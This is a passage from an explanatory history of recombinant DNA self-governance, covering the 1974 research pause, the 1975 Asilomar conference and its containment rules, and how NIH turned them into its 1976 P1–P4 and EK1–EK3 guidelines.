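# Recombinant DNA Self-Governance: What Became of the Scientists' Rules After Asilomar

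## What is recombinant DNA, and why did scientists halt some of their own experiments in 1974?

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different sources, usually so that a living cell will copy it. Researchers in California developed the method between 1971 and 1973, and it soon became the ordinary way to isolate and study genes or to make microbes produce human proteins such as insulin. In July 1974, eleven American scientists publicly asked colleagues everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. In February 1975, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference center in Pacific Grove, California, and agreed on safety rules under which the work could resume. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder of American biomedical research, issued its own rules in 1976, which built on the Asilomar rules.

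The 1975 meeting now known as Asilomar is the standard example of self-governance in science, in which members of a field make rules for themselves without a law that compels them. Admirers and critics mostly agree that it mattered, but it is much less clear how long the scientists' influence lasted and what it covered. The technique is described first because the 1974 pause makes little sense without it.

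### Cutting, joining and copying

A bacterium keeps most of its genes on one long DNA molecule, its chromosome. Many bacteria also carry plasmids, small separate rings of DNA that the cell copies and that can pass from one bacterium to another. Plasmids are good carriers for added DNA because the cell also copies whatever a researcher has spliced into them.

Biologists open the ring with restriction enzymes, proteins that bacteria use to cut up foreign DNA. One of these, EcoRI, came from Herbert Boyer's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco. It cuts DNA wherever the six-letter sequence GAATTC occurs, at slightly different points on the two strands, leaving a short single-stranded tail on each end. Any two of these tails can pair, so a piece of frog DNA cut with EcoRI will stick to a bacterial plasmid cut with EcoRI as readily as to the DNA it was cut from. A second enzyme,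 DNA ligase, seals the joint.

The researcher then treats the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* with calcium, which makes some of the cells take in the rings, and spreads the cells on a dish containing an antibiotic. If the plasmid carries a gene for resistance to that antibiotic, only cells that took in a plasmid will grow. Each survivor multiplies into a colony, called a clone, whose cells all hold copies of the same spliced ring. This turns a few molecules of the foreign gene into billions.

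### The experiment that Janet Mertz did not do

Mertz joined Paul Berg's biochemistry laboratory at Stanford University as a graduate student in December 1970. The laboratory worked on SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Berg (2008) recalled in *Meetings that changed the world* that he aimed to use the virus to carry new genes into mammalian cells. According to Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, a history based on archives and interviews, Mertz instead planned to put SV40 genes into *E. coli*, let the bacteria copy them, and return the copies to mammalian cells to learn what each gene did.

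In June 1971 she described this plan on a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Her instructor, Robert Pollack, was appalled and telephoned Berg on June 28. SV40 could make human cells in a culture dish look like tumor cells. The virus does not naturally grow in *E. coli*, but *E. coli* is, as Pollack put it, "a bug that grows in your gut". He worried that a bacterium carrying the virus's genes might settle in a laboratory worker and spread to other people.

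Two facts made the concern harder to dismiss. SV40 had already contaminated polio vaccine, which manufacturers grew in monkey kidney cells, and many recipients carried antibodies to it. The available records showed no rise in cancer among them, but nobody considered the records conclusive. Laboratory safety practices were also lax. Donald Fredrickson, who directed NIH in the later 1970s, wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) that researchers handled viruses on open benches and drew up cultures by mouth through cotton-plugged pipettes. Norton Zinder, a microbiologist at Rockefeller University, recalled that most of the early workers came from biochemistry or molecular biology and "had very little microbiological training". When Berg later tested his own staff, none had fallen ill, but all had antibodies to SV40, a clear sign that the virus had entered their bodies in the lab.

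Geneticists had a respectable answer to Pollack. They used a strain of *E. coli* called K-12, which had lived in laboratories since the 1920s, and most of them thought it could no longer survive anywhere else. The counterargument, described in *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson 2010), was that K-12 might transfer a plasmid to a hardier strain before it died. In 1971 no one had measured how likely that was.

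Berg at first dismissed the objection but then asked other people about it, according to Cobb's *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (2025). At a summer school in Sicily, some eighty scientists and students argued over his plans until midnight. He wanted to discuss health hazards, but the younger Europeans were more interested in human engineering. He also visited virologists at NIH, in a building whose laboratories commemorated scientists who had died of infections caught at work. By the end of 1971 he had decided to hold off on the experiment. His colleague David Jackson had by then joined SV40 DNA to a bacterial plasmid in a test tube, making the first recombinant molecule from two unrelated species, but nobody in the laboratory put it into a living cell.

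Mertz went further than her supervisor and gave up the cloning project. She later said that whether society wanted such discoveries was "not for us, as scientists, to decide". Her next work nevertheless made cloning easy. While studying SV40 by other means in 1972, she cut its circular DNA with EcoRI and put the opened strands into cells. She told The Scientist that the DNA she got back had become circular again and regained its cutting site. She and Ronald Davis, a young Stanford professor, traced this to the sticky tails and published the method that November. When someone at a meeting asked whether she had put her own hybrids into *E. coli*, she said she had sterilized them in an autoclave.

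Berg meanwhile organized a Conference on Biohazards in Biological Research, held in January 1973, also at Asilomar. The hundred or so participants mainly discussed tumor viruses and found no case in which one had caused human cancer. Participants differed widely on risk. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable given the lives that cancer research would save. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, replied that the dead might be people with no connection to the work.

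### A vote on the last morning

Other scientists went ahead after Berg held back. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist, studied plasmids that make bacteria resistant to antibiotics. In November 1972 he met Boyer at a conference in Hawaii and proposed that they combine his plasmids with Boyer's enzyme. By March 1973 they had spliced two resistance plasmids together and found that *E. coli* copied the hybrid.

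Cohen wanted to keep this quiet until publication, but Boyer described it that June at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, one of a series of informal, unrecorded summer meetings. Someone remarked that scientists could now combine any DNA. Two participants asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, for time to discuss the dangers, and the chairs gave them half an hour on the final morning. The participants still there voted to write to the National Academy of Sciences, a body of eminent scientists that advises the US government.

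In their draft, Singer and Söll (1973) called certain hybrid molecules "potentially hazardous to both laboratory workers and the public" and asked for a study committee, which might recommend guidelines if they seemed necessary. In the published version, they wrote slightly more mildly that the molecules "may prove hazardous". The participants had come to the meeting to discuss something else, and many had missed the vote, so the chairs had mailed the draft to all of them. Peterson reports that support for writing to the Academy was strong but that only a slim majority wanted the letter in the journal *Science*. It appeared there in September 1973, which made the issue public.

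That summer another of Berg's students, John Morrow, joined Cohen and Boyer to put a frog gene into *E. coli*. He chose the gene partly because it seemed unlikely to alarm anyone. The bacteria copied it and transcribed it into RNA, the first step toward making a protein. Bacteria might do the same with a human gene, so the result increased both the fears and the commercial hopes. Stanford filed for a patent in November 1974.

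### What the Berg letter asked for

The Academy turned to Berg, who gathered six colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 17, 1974. They decided to hold an international conference early in 1975, but realized that someone would probably do the worrying experiments before then. Scientists had been writing to request plasmids for the kind of tumor-virus work that Berg had given up, and he says in Time's *Doomsday* that he was "really shocked."

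The result was a one-page letter by Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which appeared in *Science* on July 26. The signers asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment:

- Type 1 covered new plasmids that might bring antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacterial strains that lacked them. It also covered plasmids with new combinations of resistance to medically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already existed in nature.
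- Type 2 covered joining any DNA from tumor viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

The signers were less strict about experiments that put ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. Because many animal cells contain sequences in common with certain tumor viruses, they asked scientists to weigh such plans carefully and not undertake them "lightly", but they did not ask anyone to stop. This was a compromise, as the group at MIT had agreed on the first two types of experiment but disagreed about this third type, which covered a much wider range of work.

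Mertz's 1971 plan would have been a Type 2 experiment, while Morrow's frog gene experiment belonged to the class that required only care. Later summaries often blur this distinction. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, for instance, describes a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research as a whole. The actual pause was much narrower, which is part of why people could accept it.

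The signers also asked the NIH director to consider setting up an advisory committee to oversee experiments that would measure the hazards, develop ways to keep the molecules from spreading, and write guidelines for researchers. They acknowledged that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and accepted that worthwhile experiments would be delayed or never done.

The MIT group had included no plasmid specialist. According to Fredrickson, who follows the journalist John Lear, Cohen feared that the restrictions would fall on his own field and threatened to publish a separate letter. Berg invited him to sign, and Boyer, Davis and another Stanford scientist signed too, so the signatories now included the people best placed to break the pause. The Academy's president insisted that the document come from an Academy committee so that it would not look like a private note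 among friends.

### How well the pause held

Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, wrote that the moratorium "was universally observed" despite widespread consternation, and the National Library of Medicine uses the same three words. Both claims call for a little caution, because Berg and Singer were looking back on their own work and nobody in 1974 had the job of checking. Still, no violation became part of the historical account, in a field where rivals watched one another closely.

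The pause was not voluntary everywhere. Britain was already alarmed because smallpox had escaped from a London laboratory in March 1973 and killed two people. After the Berg letter, the British Medical Research Council in effect banned the listed experiments in research it funded. In France, government reviewers imposed a similar halt through their grant decisions. A commercial supplier also shipped enzymes to Singer's laboratory with a printed notice that they were not for the deferred experiments.

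Many scientists complained about the pause. The British bacteriologist E. S. Anderson argued that careless use of antibiotics put more pressure on bacteria than all the world's researchers could. Some Europeans suspected the Americans' motives. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes the Zürich biologist Charles Weissmann, who had heard a colleague complain that the Americans were creating a "closed shop" because they had the first results and were now asking everyone else to wait.

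### Why a pause was possible in 1974

The field was tiny, so agreement had to reach a few hundred people at most. The Gordon Conference had 143 registered participants, and a European workshop on the cutting enzymes in 1972 drew about fifty. The same people met several times a year, and many had trained in one another's laboratories. Cassata and de Chadarevian show that the contents of the Berg letter circulated at two such meetings, in Belgium and at Cold Spring Harbor, weeks before publication. Key materials also came from very few people, with Cohen supplying the plasmid and Boyer much of the enzyme. Cobb corrects the legend by pointing out that most molecular biologists took no part in any of this.

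NIH funded the great majority of American recombinant DNA projects, and its grantees were used to guidance from its committees. Because it could withhold grants, it did not need a statute to get their attention. Only eight of the 143 people at the Gordon Conference came from private industry, so funders could influence nearly everyone in the field.

The scientists also acted out of self-interest. Berg later wrote that they "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology", a remark quoted in *Trust in Science*, a paper on proposals to ban the editing of inheritable human genes. Stopping a few experiments for some months was a small setback compared with such restrictions.

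These conditions helped, but they did not guarantee good behavior. In 1971 and 1972 Andrew Lewis, an NIH virologist, tried to attach safety conditions to the hybrid viruses he shared with other laboratories. Watson, who ran Cold Spring Harbor, pressed him hard for samples. NIH adopted Lewis's idea of a signed agreement, but according to Fredrickson a number of the researchers who signed it then broke it. They belonged to much the same small community, and many depended on the same funder. The 1974 pause also had publicity, the signatures of the field's leaders, and an expected end, since the conference was only seven months away, and probably all three mattered.

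### Four measures of lasting influence

In 1995, Berg and Singer reported that most recombinant DNA experiments were no longer regulated at all. They counted this as a success because the rules had loosened as the evidence came in, though someone who measured influence by the number of rules still in force would call it a failure. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, places Asilomar's legacy in its approach to self-regulation and explicitly not in the specific rules. Judging whether the scientists' influence lasted requires specifying what they influenced, and the Berg letter already contains four candidates.

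- The scientists' questions: could a harmless microbe become harmful, and could it spread? To check, compare the hazards in the 1974 letter with those that later regulators required people to assess.
- The content of their rules, beginning with the two deferred types. To check, follow each restriction through the later versions of the NIH rules and see which remain.
- Their power to decide, which eleven researchers exercised in 1974 simply by publishing a page in a journal. To check, ask at each later date who could approve or stop an experiment or a product.
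- The institutions they founded, above all the NIH advisory committee they asked for. To check, see whether each body still exists and still does the job its founders gave it.

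## What did the 1975 Asilomar meeting decide, and what did it leave out?

The 1974 letter had called for a conference on how the paused work might safely resume. The conference met from February 24 to 27, 1975. The participants ended the pause, agreed that precautions should match the estimated danger of each experiment, and kept a short list of experiments on hold. The organizers had limited the agenda to laboratory safety, a choice historians still debate.

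### Who came, and who chose them

Berg chaired the organizing committee. Its other active members were David Baltimore of MIT, Maxine Singer, Richard Roblin of Harvard Medical School and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* puts attendance at 155: 83 people from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. The committee invited people the session chairs picked, people who did or planned recombinant DNA work, and experts on its hazards. According to Fredrickson, Berg took suggestions but decided the final list himself.

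The participants included many molecular biologists but few people from other fields. Four lawyers came, along with a few people from companies such as General Electric and the drugmaker Searle. Neither Mertz nor Pollack, whose exchange in 1971 had started the argument, is on Fredrickson's list of participants. Nobody represented laboratory technicians, who would have been the first people exposed to any hazard. Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later regretted the lack of "ecologists with a global point of view".

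Journalists could attend if they filed nothing until the meeting ended. The organizers taped the sessions but published no proceedings, and they asked the National Academy of Sciences to keep the tapes from circulating.

Berg told Brenner that he "desperately" needed Europeans on the committee because otherwise nobody would see the meeting as international. The European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO), a private association of leading researchers founded in 1964, co-sponsored the conference and sent five delegates to report back. The Western European governments that funded EMBO's fellowships and courses allotted about $6,000 for travel. Cassata and de Chadarevian count 35 European scientists at Asilomar, more than half of them EMBO members.

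### What the working groups proposed

Three working groups prepared proposals. Richard Novick's group covered plasmids and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) and arrived with a long, strict report. Aaron Shatkin's group, which covered animal viruses, had misunderstood the schedule. It arrived on Sunday night without a draft and began one after dinner. Donald Brown's group covered DNA from animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus.

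On Monday Baltimore warned the audience that if it could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Agreement seemed unlikely on Tuesday, when Novick presented more detail than most listeners could absorb. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel-winning geneticist at Stanford, feared the proposals "crystallizing into legislation". E. S. Anderson, the British bacteriologist who had scorned the pause, asked which panel members had handled organisms that cause epidemics. The panel sheepishly admitted that it had too little experience. Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, now wanted the pause to end without Novick's restrictions. Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

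Brenner offered a way forward that afternoon when he led a session on biological containment, the use of host organisms and carrier DNA that are unlikely to survive or spread outside the laboratory. Until then the discussion had centered on physical containment, which relies on laboratory design and practice to keep organisms in. Few institutions had the strictest kind of laboratory, but any competent geneticist could try to make a bacterium less able to survive outside one. Some phage researchers worked late that night and had a design for a safer phage by morning.

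Shatkin's group proposed that most work with animal viruses follow the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately risky tumor viruses. Andrew Lewis, the NIH virologist who had tried to attach safety conditions to his own hybrid viruses, was the only member to dissent. He also wanted researchers to wait for safer carriers. A day later all eight members signed a version that endorsed both kinds of containment.

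Brown's group listed three ways DNA from higher organisms might do harm once inside bacteria. A gene might work there and make a poison. The DNA might make the bacterium more virulent or let it live somewhere new. Or the DNA might get into an animal or plant and change its cells. The group put "shotgun" experiments, which clone random fragments of an organism's whole DNA, in its highest class of hazard, which dismayed people who had no high-security laboratory. Nobody yet knew whether bacteria could make protein from animal genes, and the only way to find out was to do the experiments suspected of being dangerous.

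### The lawyers' evening

Daniel Singer, a lawyer and Maxine Singer's husband, had recruited a panel for Wednesday evening. Alexander Capron, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the scientists that some regulation was necessary and that public bodies would insist on a say in it. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University then explained that an injured person could sue for negligence, and that under strict liability a court might award damages without finding anyone at fault. He added that federal workplace regulators might step in, and that the Secretary of Labor might end up with final authority over recombinant DNA.

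The possibility came up several more times before the session ended. In Fredrickson's account, the lawyers' predictions made the scientists more determined to unite and finish the job themselves. That was partly the panel's purpose. In *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015), one of the four non-scientists recalls that the assignment was to make the scientists aware of "how severe societal sanctions would be" if a dangerous organism escaped.

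### The vote

The organizers spent the night drafting a provisional statement and presented it to the participants at 8:30 on Thursday morning, with a noon deadline. Berg hoped to avoid voting paragraph by paragraph. Brenner forced a first show of hands on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over," and nearly everyone agreed. The details met more resistance, and one man shouted that the organizers had "prostituted" his working group's statement.

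When the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a vote on the whole text. Cohen protested that he could not support it without seeing the wording. Richard Roberts of Cold Spring Harbor counted about four hands against, including those of Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. Kourilsky and the geneticist Waclaw Szybalski later said they had also voted no. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015) reports that Watson and Lederberg objected because regulating risks nobody could measure in advance might bring police into the laboratory.

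Berg and colleagues called the acceptance "nearly unanimous". That is fair for the principle, but the participants had approved a draft, which the organizers then rewrote in light of the votes and later letters. The participants never discussed the draft's fifth section, on compliance. The organizers left it out of the final text, partly because it applied mainly to American institutions, and attached a possible monitoring scheme to their own report. As a result, the published rules included no way to check whether anyone followed them.

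### The Summary Statement

The Academy approved the final text on May 20, and it appeared in June in *Science* and in the Academy's *Proceedings*. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out two principles. Researchers should make containment an essential part of an experiment's design, and match the effectiveness of the containment to the estimated risk as closely as possible. The organizers conceded that the estimates would be "difficult and intuitive at first".

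They described four levels of containment, each of which adds to the one before.

| Level | Main precautions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal risk | Laboratory coats; no eating, drinking or smoking; prompt disinfection | Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature |
| Low risk | No pipetting by mouth; laboratory staff only; safety cabinets for work that throws up droplets | Cloning DNA from a frog or other cold-blooded animal |
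| Moderate risk | Gloves; filtered vacuum lines; air pressure kept below that outside; weakened hosts and carriers | Cloning random fragments of monkey or human DNA |
| High risk | Air locks; showers on leaving; treated air and waste; rigorously tested hosts and carriers | Giving a highly virulent human pathogen resistance to another useful antibiotic |

Physical and biological containment could partly replace each other. If a researcher could document that a host survived poorly outside the laboratory, the physical requirements might be less strict. The organizers expected weakened strains to make the work safer "by many orders of magnitude" and promised to share them freely, but insisted that researchers test them rigorously before relying on them.

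The new rules loosened some of the 1974 letter's restrictions and tightened others. Researchers could now put tumor-virus DNA into bacteria, as Mertz had planned, if they used a weakened host and a moderate-risk laboratory. They could also extend the antibiotic resistance of human pathogens under moderate or high containment. The 1974 letter had asked only for careful thought about cloning mammalian DNA, but the Statement required a moderate-risk laboratory and a weakened host, because the organizers suspected that the DNA of warm-blooded animals might contain hidden viruses able to infect people. The weakened hosts were still being developed in February 1975, so researchers who wanted to clone random mammalian fragments now had to wait for them, even though the pause had ended.

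Three kinds of experiment stayed off limits for the time being:

- cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, meaning Classes III to V on the US government's list of disease agents;
- cloning DNA that contains toxin genes;
- growing more than 10 liters of culture with recombinant DNA that could make products harmful to people, animals or plants.

The rest of the text covers what the organizers did not know and how to find it out. They called their risk classes interim, expected to move them "upward or downward" with experience, and wanted standards to be strictest at the beginning. They knew little about whether laboratory bacteria survive outdoors, and even less about whether added DNA would help or hinder them. Molecular biologists did not normally do experiments on such questions, so the organizers wanted them to work with specialists in infection and microbial ecology, and to have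 answers before anyone used the technique on a large scale. They proposed annual workshops to review the evidence but did not say who would decide when a class should change.

The Asilomar recommendations left much to the head of each laboratory, who had to explain the hazards to the staff beforehand, train them for accidents, arrange health checks, and judge whether special circumstances called for more containment than the text suggested. They were meant to last only until national bodies wrote their own codes. In the United States, NIH did this in 1976, turning the four containment levels into the grades P1 to P4.

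### British advice and European follow-up

In July 1974, before the conference, Britain set up a working party under Eric Ashby, a former vice-chancellor of Cambridge University, to weigh the benefits and hazards of the technique. Brenner belonged to it and kept Berg informed. Its report, published in January 1975, concluded that suitable physical and biological containment could control the potential hazards. The Asilomar conference reached essentially the same conclusion a month later. The American rules were not simply a British product, since Novick's group had also proposed crippled plasmids, but Brenner arrived with a worked-out position. Michael Rogers, who covered the conference for *Rolling Stone*, called him "the single most forceful presence at Asilomar", and Fredrickson notes that a number of later commentators agreed.

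European scientists also supplied some of the best evidence. Anderson and another British researcher, William Smith, presented experiments indicating that *E. coli* K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. The debate moved too fast for participants to make much use of these results.

On the last day of the meeting, John Tooze, an EMBO official, and other delegates wrote a first report. That July the delegation advised the governments that funded EMBO to treat the Ashby and Asilomar reports as interim guidelines for European scientists, and proposed a standing committee on recombinant DNA. The governments agreed, but the British insisted that the committee handle only technical matters and leave regulation and legislation to each country, so EMBO's role was advisory.

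### What the organizers ruled out

In his opening remarks Baltimore set two subjects aside: the genetic engineering of human beings, and biological weapons.

Many people outside the field cared more about the first of these than about escaped bacteria. A 2025 history of the German and American debates, *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, describes how the public understood recombinant DNA in terms of 1960s hopes and fears about redesigning humanity. In 1975 the *New York Times* still linked the technique with curing disease and with "armies of obedient slaves". The researchers at Asilomar worked with microbes and viruses and had quite different aims.

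The meeting did not address biological weapons. Baltimore called recombinant DNA "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare" but said the meeting was not designed to deal with it. Novick's group had brought a paragraph calling military uses perhaps the greatest potential hazard and urging a treaty to prohibit them. Baltimore explained that the organizers had deliberately dropped it because some people saw the matter as a "philosophical question of rights of free inquiry". Cobb, drawing on the historian Susan Wright's study of the tapes, describes participants trying in the final session to add that some experiments should never take place under any circumstances, while Berg and Baltimore resisted. Berg's substitute, which passed with few dissenters, said that some experiments should not take place with any containment available "today". It did not mention weapons or rule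 out those experiments in the future.

Three months later Baltimore (1975) wrote to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency on behalf of the American organizers. He gave a new reason for their not having discussed weapons: they were "more concerned about the potential public health consequences" of current research. He asked whether the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty against developing and stockpiling such weapons, covered recombinant DNA. The treaty had taken effect on March 26, 1975, a month after the conference (Imperiale and Casadevall, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, 2025). In 1980 its member states confirmed that it covered the technique.

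Matthew Meselson of Harvard would have been the obvious person to raise the subject. He had isolated a restriction enzyme in 1968 and helped persuade President Nixon to give up biological weapons. Cobb found no sign in the archives that anyone considered inviting him.

The program also left out commercialization, although Stanford had filed for its patent three months earlier. Yi shows that Berg knew of the patent effort, and quotes a participant who later complained that the meeting "did little or nothing" about what business-driven biotechnology would do to universities and society.

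On Wednesday morning the participants received a letter from the genetics group of Science for the People, an organization of politically radical scientists. The signers of the *Open Letter to the Asilomar Conference on Hazards of Recombinant DNA*, by Ausubel, Beckwith and colleagues, were bacterial geneticists and molecular biologists themselves, and Jonathan Beckwith had led the first team to isolate a gene. They wrote that decisions of this kind "must not be made without public participation", doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference never formally discussed the letter, which Brenner said most people "just read and threw away". Nobody from the group attended. Jonathan King, one of the signers, said it would have been "a set-up" to have "one left guy" among a hundred and fifty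 people.

### The dispute over the narrow agenda

Several scholars have built on that complaint, including the sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, the historian Charles Weiner, Hurlbut, and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard. They argue that recombinant DNA raised political questions about what the technique was for, who would benefit, and who might impose a risk on whom. By asking only how to contain microbes, the organizers turned these questions into a technical problem that it seemed natural for scientists alone to solve.

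Defenders, including Berg, Singer and the bioethicist LeRoy Walters, reply that the narrow agenda made agreement possible. Berg has argued that human genetic engineering was speculative in 1975, while laboratory safety needed an immediate answer. Berg and Singer also credit the conference with opening "an exceptional era" of public discussion of science policy, nearly the opposite of the critics' account.

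The defenders are most convincing on human genetic engineering. Nobody in 1975 could alter a person's genes in any controlled way, and Berg had already watched participants at the summer school in Sicily argue about the subject without agreeing on any rules. Three and a half days at Asilomar were unlikely to produce agreement either.

Novick's paragraph on weapons asked governments to act and would not have restricted anyone's ordinary research. The organizers feared a split, but participants easily accepted Berg's vaguer sentence, so a plain statement against weapons might have passed too. It probably would have changed little, because the Soviet Union had started a weapons program using recombinant DNA before the conference met and continued it after joining the treaty.

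The critics have the better argument about who took part. The organizers could have invited laboratory staff, ecologists or members of the public without adding any topics. Britain soon tried a similar approach with its Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group, which a second working party proposed in 1976. The group included representatives of laboratory employees and the public, and it reviewed experiments case by case. As a standing committee, it had more time to learn than the Asilomar participants did, but its example still weakens the claim that only specialists could handle the subject.

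The specialists at Asilomar also lacked some of the expertise they needed. Anderson's question to the plasmid panel had exposed this, and the organizers admitted it when they asked for help from people who study infection. Inviting a wider range of people might have improved the technical answer as well as the politics.

Whoever was invited, the meeting could not have had authority over people who did not attend, as the lawyers had said. Science for the People soon took its case to the NIH committee drafting the American rules. In a letter to the committee's members, the group complained that many criticisms had been "brushed aside".

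## How did the scientists' agreement become government rules, and why did Congress not make them law?

The NIH committee that Science for the People wrote to existed before the Asilomar agreement. The government created it on October 7, 1974, about ten weeks after the Berg letter asked for one. Its job was to write rules for recombinant DNA research and plan tests of the hazards. It became known as the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, or RAC.

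Fredrickson reports that the RAC first met the day after Asilomar ended and adopted the participants' provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), a government notice that reprints the finished rules and the reasons for them, lists sixteen committee members, ten of whom had been at Asilomar. Of those ten, David Hogness of Stanford had signed the Berg letter, and Waclaw Szybalski had voted against the Asilomar statement.

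### Three drafts and a public hearing

In May 1975 the RAC asked a subcommittee under Hogness for a first draft, and in July the full committee revised it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. Most of the critics who wrote letters in response thought the proposed rules too lax, and others thought them too strict. A new subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter, a biophysicist at Evergreen State College in Washington State, wrote a third version. When the RAC met in La Jolla, California, that December, its members compared the three versions side by side in one document and voted on each item. In their introduction they wrote that for the moment the hazards could be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but not known.

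The chairman, DeWitt Stetten, telephoned Fredrickson to say that the country had its rules. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that Stetten came back to the meeting with drooping shoulders and told the members, "He wants to have a public hearing on them."

Fredrickson had become NIH director only that summer, and by his own account he had "barely heard of restriction enzymes" when the problem reached him. The director had long had the authority to issue guidelines for NIH-supported researchers without a hearing, but Fredrickson wanted one because he expected critics to attack any rules he issued, perhaps in court. Many scientists resented his decision to hold it.

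The hearing took place at NIH on February 9 and 10, 1976, before the director's advisory committee. Fredrickson had added people with backgrounds in law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. David Bazelon, a federal judge, said that "if the public doesn't accept it, it just isn't worth a God-dam," which was the remark Fredrickson remembered best.

Fredrickson then sent the RAC a list of the critics' questions, considered its answers, and made the final decisions himself. He accepted most of what the scientists had written but overruled them on several points:

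- The RAC's draft allowed researchers to release engineered organisms into the environment once tests had left no reasonable doubt that they were safe. Fredrickson banned all deliberate release for the time being.
- The draft stated that an institution's own safety committee had no responsibility for setting containment levels. The RAC defended this passage, but Fredrickson struck it out. He did not require local committees to set levels, but they could now do so and could be stricter than NIH.
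- The RAC thought that local committees need not examine the simplest laboratories. Fredrickson wanted every laboratory checked.

Scientists had written almost all of the text, but a government official now had final authority over it. He issued it on June 23, 1976, sixteen months after Asilomar.

### Two kinds of barrier

NIH kept Asilomar's central idea, that the strength of the precautions should match the estimated danger. It wrote a detailed code that assigned each permitted experiment two grades of precaution, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

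NIH defined four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, which corresponded to Asilomar's minimal, low, moderate and high risk but were more detailed. P1 and P2 laboratories were ordinary rooms with open benches, though P2 staff limited access during experiments. P3 laboratories were separated from public areas, and staff handled open vessels only in safety cabinets. A P4 laboratory was a separate building or a sealed zone, where staff worked through gloves attached to gas-tight cabinets. NIH reviewed these facilities itself.

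Biological containment for experiments in *E. coli* had three levels, EK1 to EK3. EK1 used the ordinary laboratory strain K-12 with a plasmid that could not move to another cell on its own, or with a similarly limited phage. For EK2, researchers had to weaken the bacterium or its carrier and show in laboratory tests that no more than one in 100 million cells could keep the added DNA going in a natural environment. For EK3, they also had to confirm this weakness in animals, including humans or other primates, and in other natural settings. Nobody could use an EK2 or EK3 system until the RAC had examined its data and NIH had certified it.

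K-12 passes through the human gut alive but seldom settles there. According to Singer (1977) in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*, people who were taking antibiotics or had certain digestive disorders were advised to stop this work until they recovered, because the bacterium might behave differently in them.

### A worked example: cloning monkey DNA

Suppose a researcher in late 1976 wanted to isolate a monkey gene. The obvious method was a shotgun experiment, in which she would clone unsorted pieces of all the DNA from a monkey's liver and search the resulting colonies for the gene.

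NIH ranked shotgun experiments with primate DNA among the most hazardous it allowed. Like the Asilomar organizers, it worried about hidden viruses, whose genes such an experiment would copy along with everything else. It also worried that bacteria might use a primate gene to make a hormone or enzyme similar enough to the human one to affect a person. Fredrickson's example was a bacterium that made insulin, which would be valuable in a sealed vessel but possibly dangerous if it could live in nature.

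The researcher could use a P3 laboratory with an EK3 organism, or a P4 laboratory with an EK2 organism. The first option was unavailable because by January 1977 nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval. Fredrickson acknowledged that the requirement would in effect "place a moratorium" on experiments that needed one. The second option was open to few people because the country had few P4 laboratories and few EK2 systems. NIH had certified the first EK2 system only in April 1976, and by the following January researchers could choose only one crippled strain with either of two plasmids, or one modified phage.

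She could reach a lower level by changing the experiment, as the table shows.

| DNA to be put into *E. coli* K-12 | Containment that NIH required |
|---|---|
| Unsorted DNA from adult monkey or human tissue | P3 with EK3, or P4 with EK2 |
| Unsorted DNA from a primate's embryonic tissue or germ cells, free of adult tissue | P3 with EK2 |
| Primate DNA purified to 99 percent before cloning, with no harmful genes | One step lower on either scale, for example P3 with EK2 |
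| A primate clone already isolated, fully described and shown to be harmless | P2 with EK1, if NIH approved |
| Unsorted DNA from mice or birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Unsorted DNA from adult frogs | P2 with EK2 |
| Unsorted DNA from harmless bacteria that already exchange genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The steps are based on the risk of copying something harmful. Embryonic tissue is less likely to have picked up viruses. Starting with a purified fragment leaves far fewer clones to search, which lowers the chance of copying a harmful gene by accident. Using a single known clone removes most of the uncertainty.

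The rules were stricter than those agreed at Asilomar, where participants had accepted unsorted primate DNA in a moderate-risk laboratory with a weakened host, roughly P3 with EK2. NIH also noted that the Asilomar wording let researchers put the part of SV40 that does not cause tumors into *E. coli* with minimal precautions, while the new rules required P3 or P4. The rules were stricter partly because critics had called the early drafts lax, and partly because nobody had data showing that a lower level was safe.

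### Experiments off limits, and the ten-liter rule

Asilomar had deferred three kinds of experiment. NIH kept all three in some form and added more. Researchers could not:

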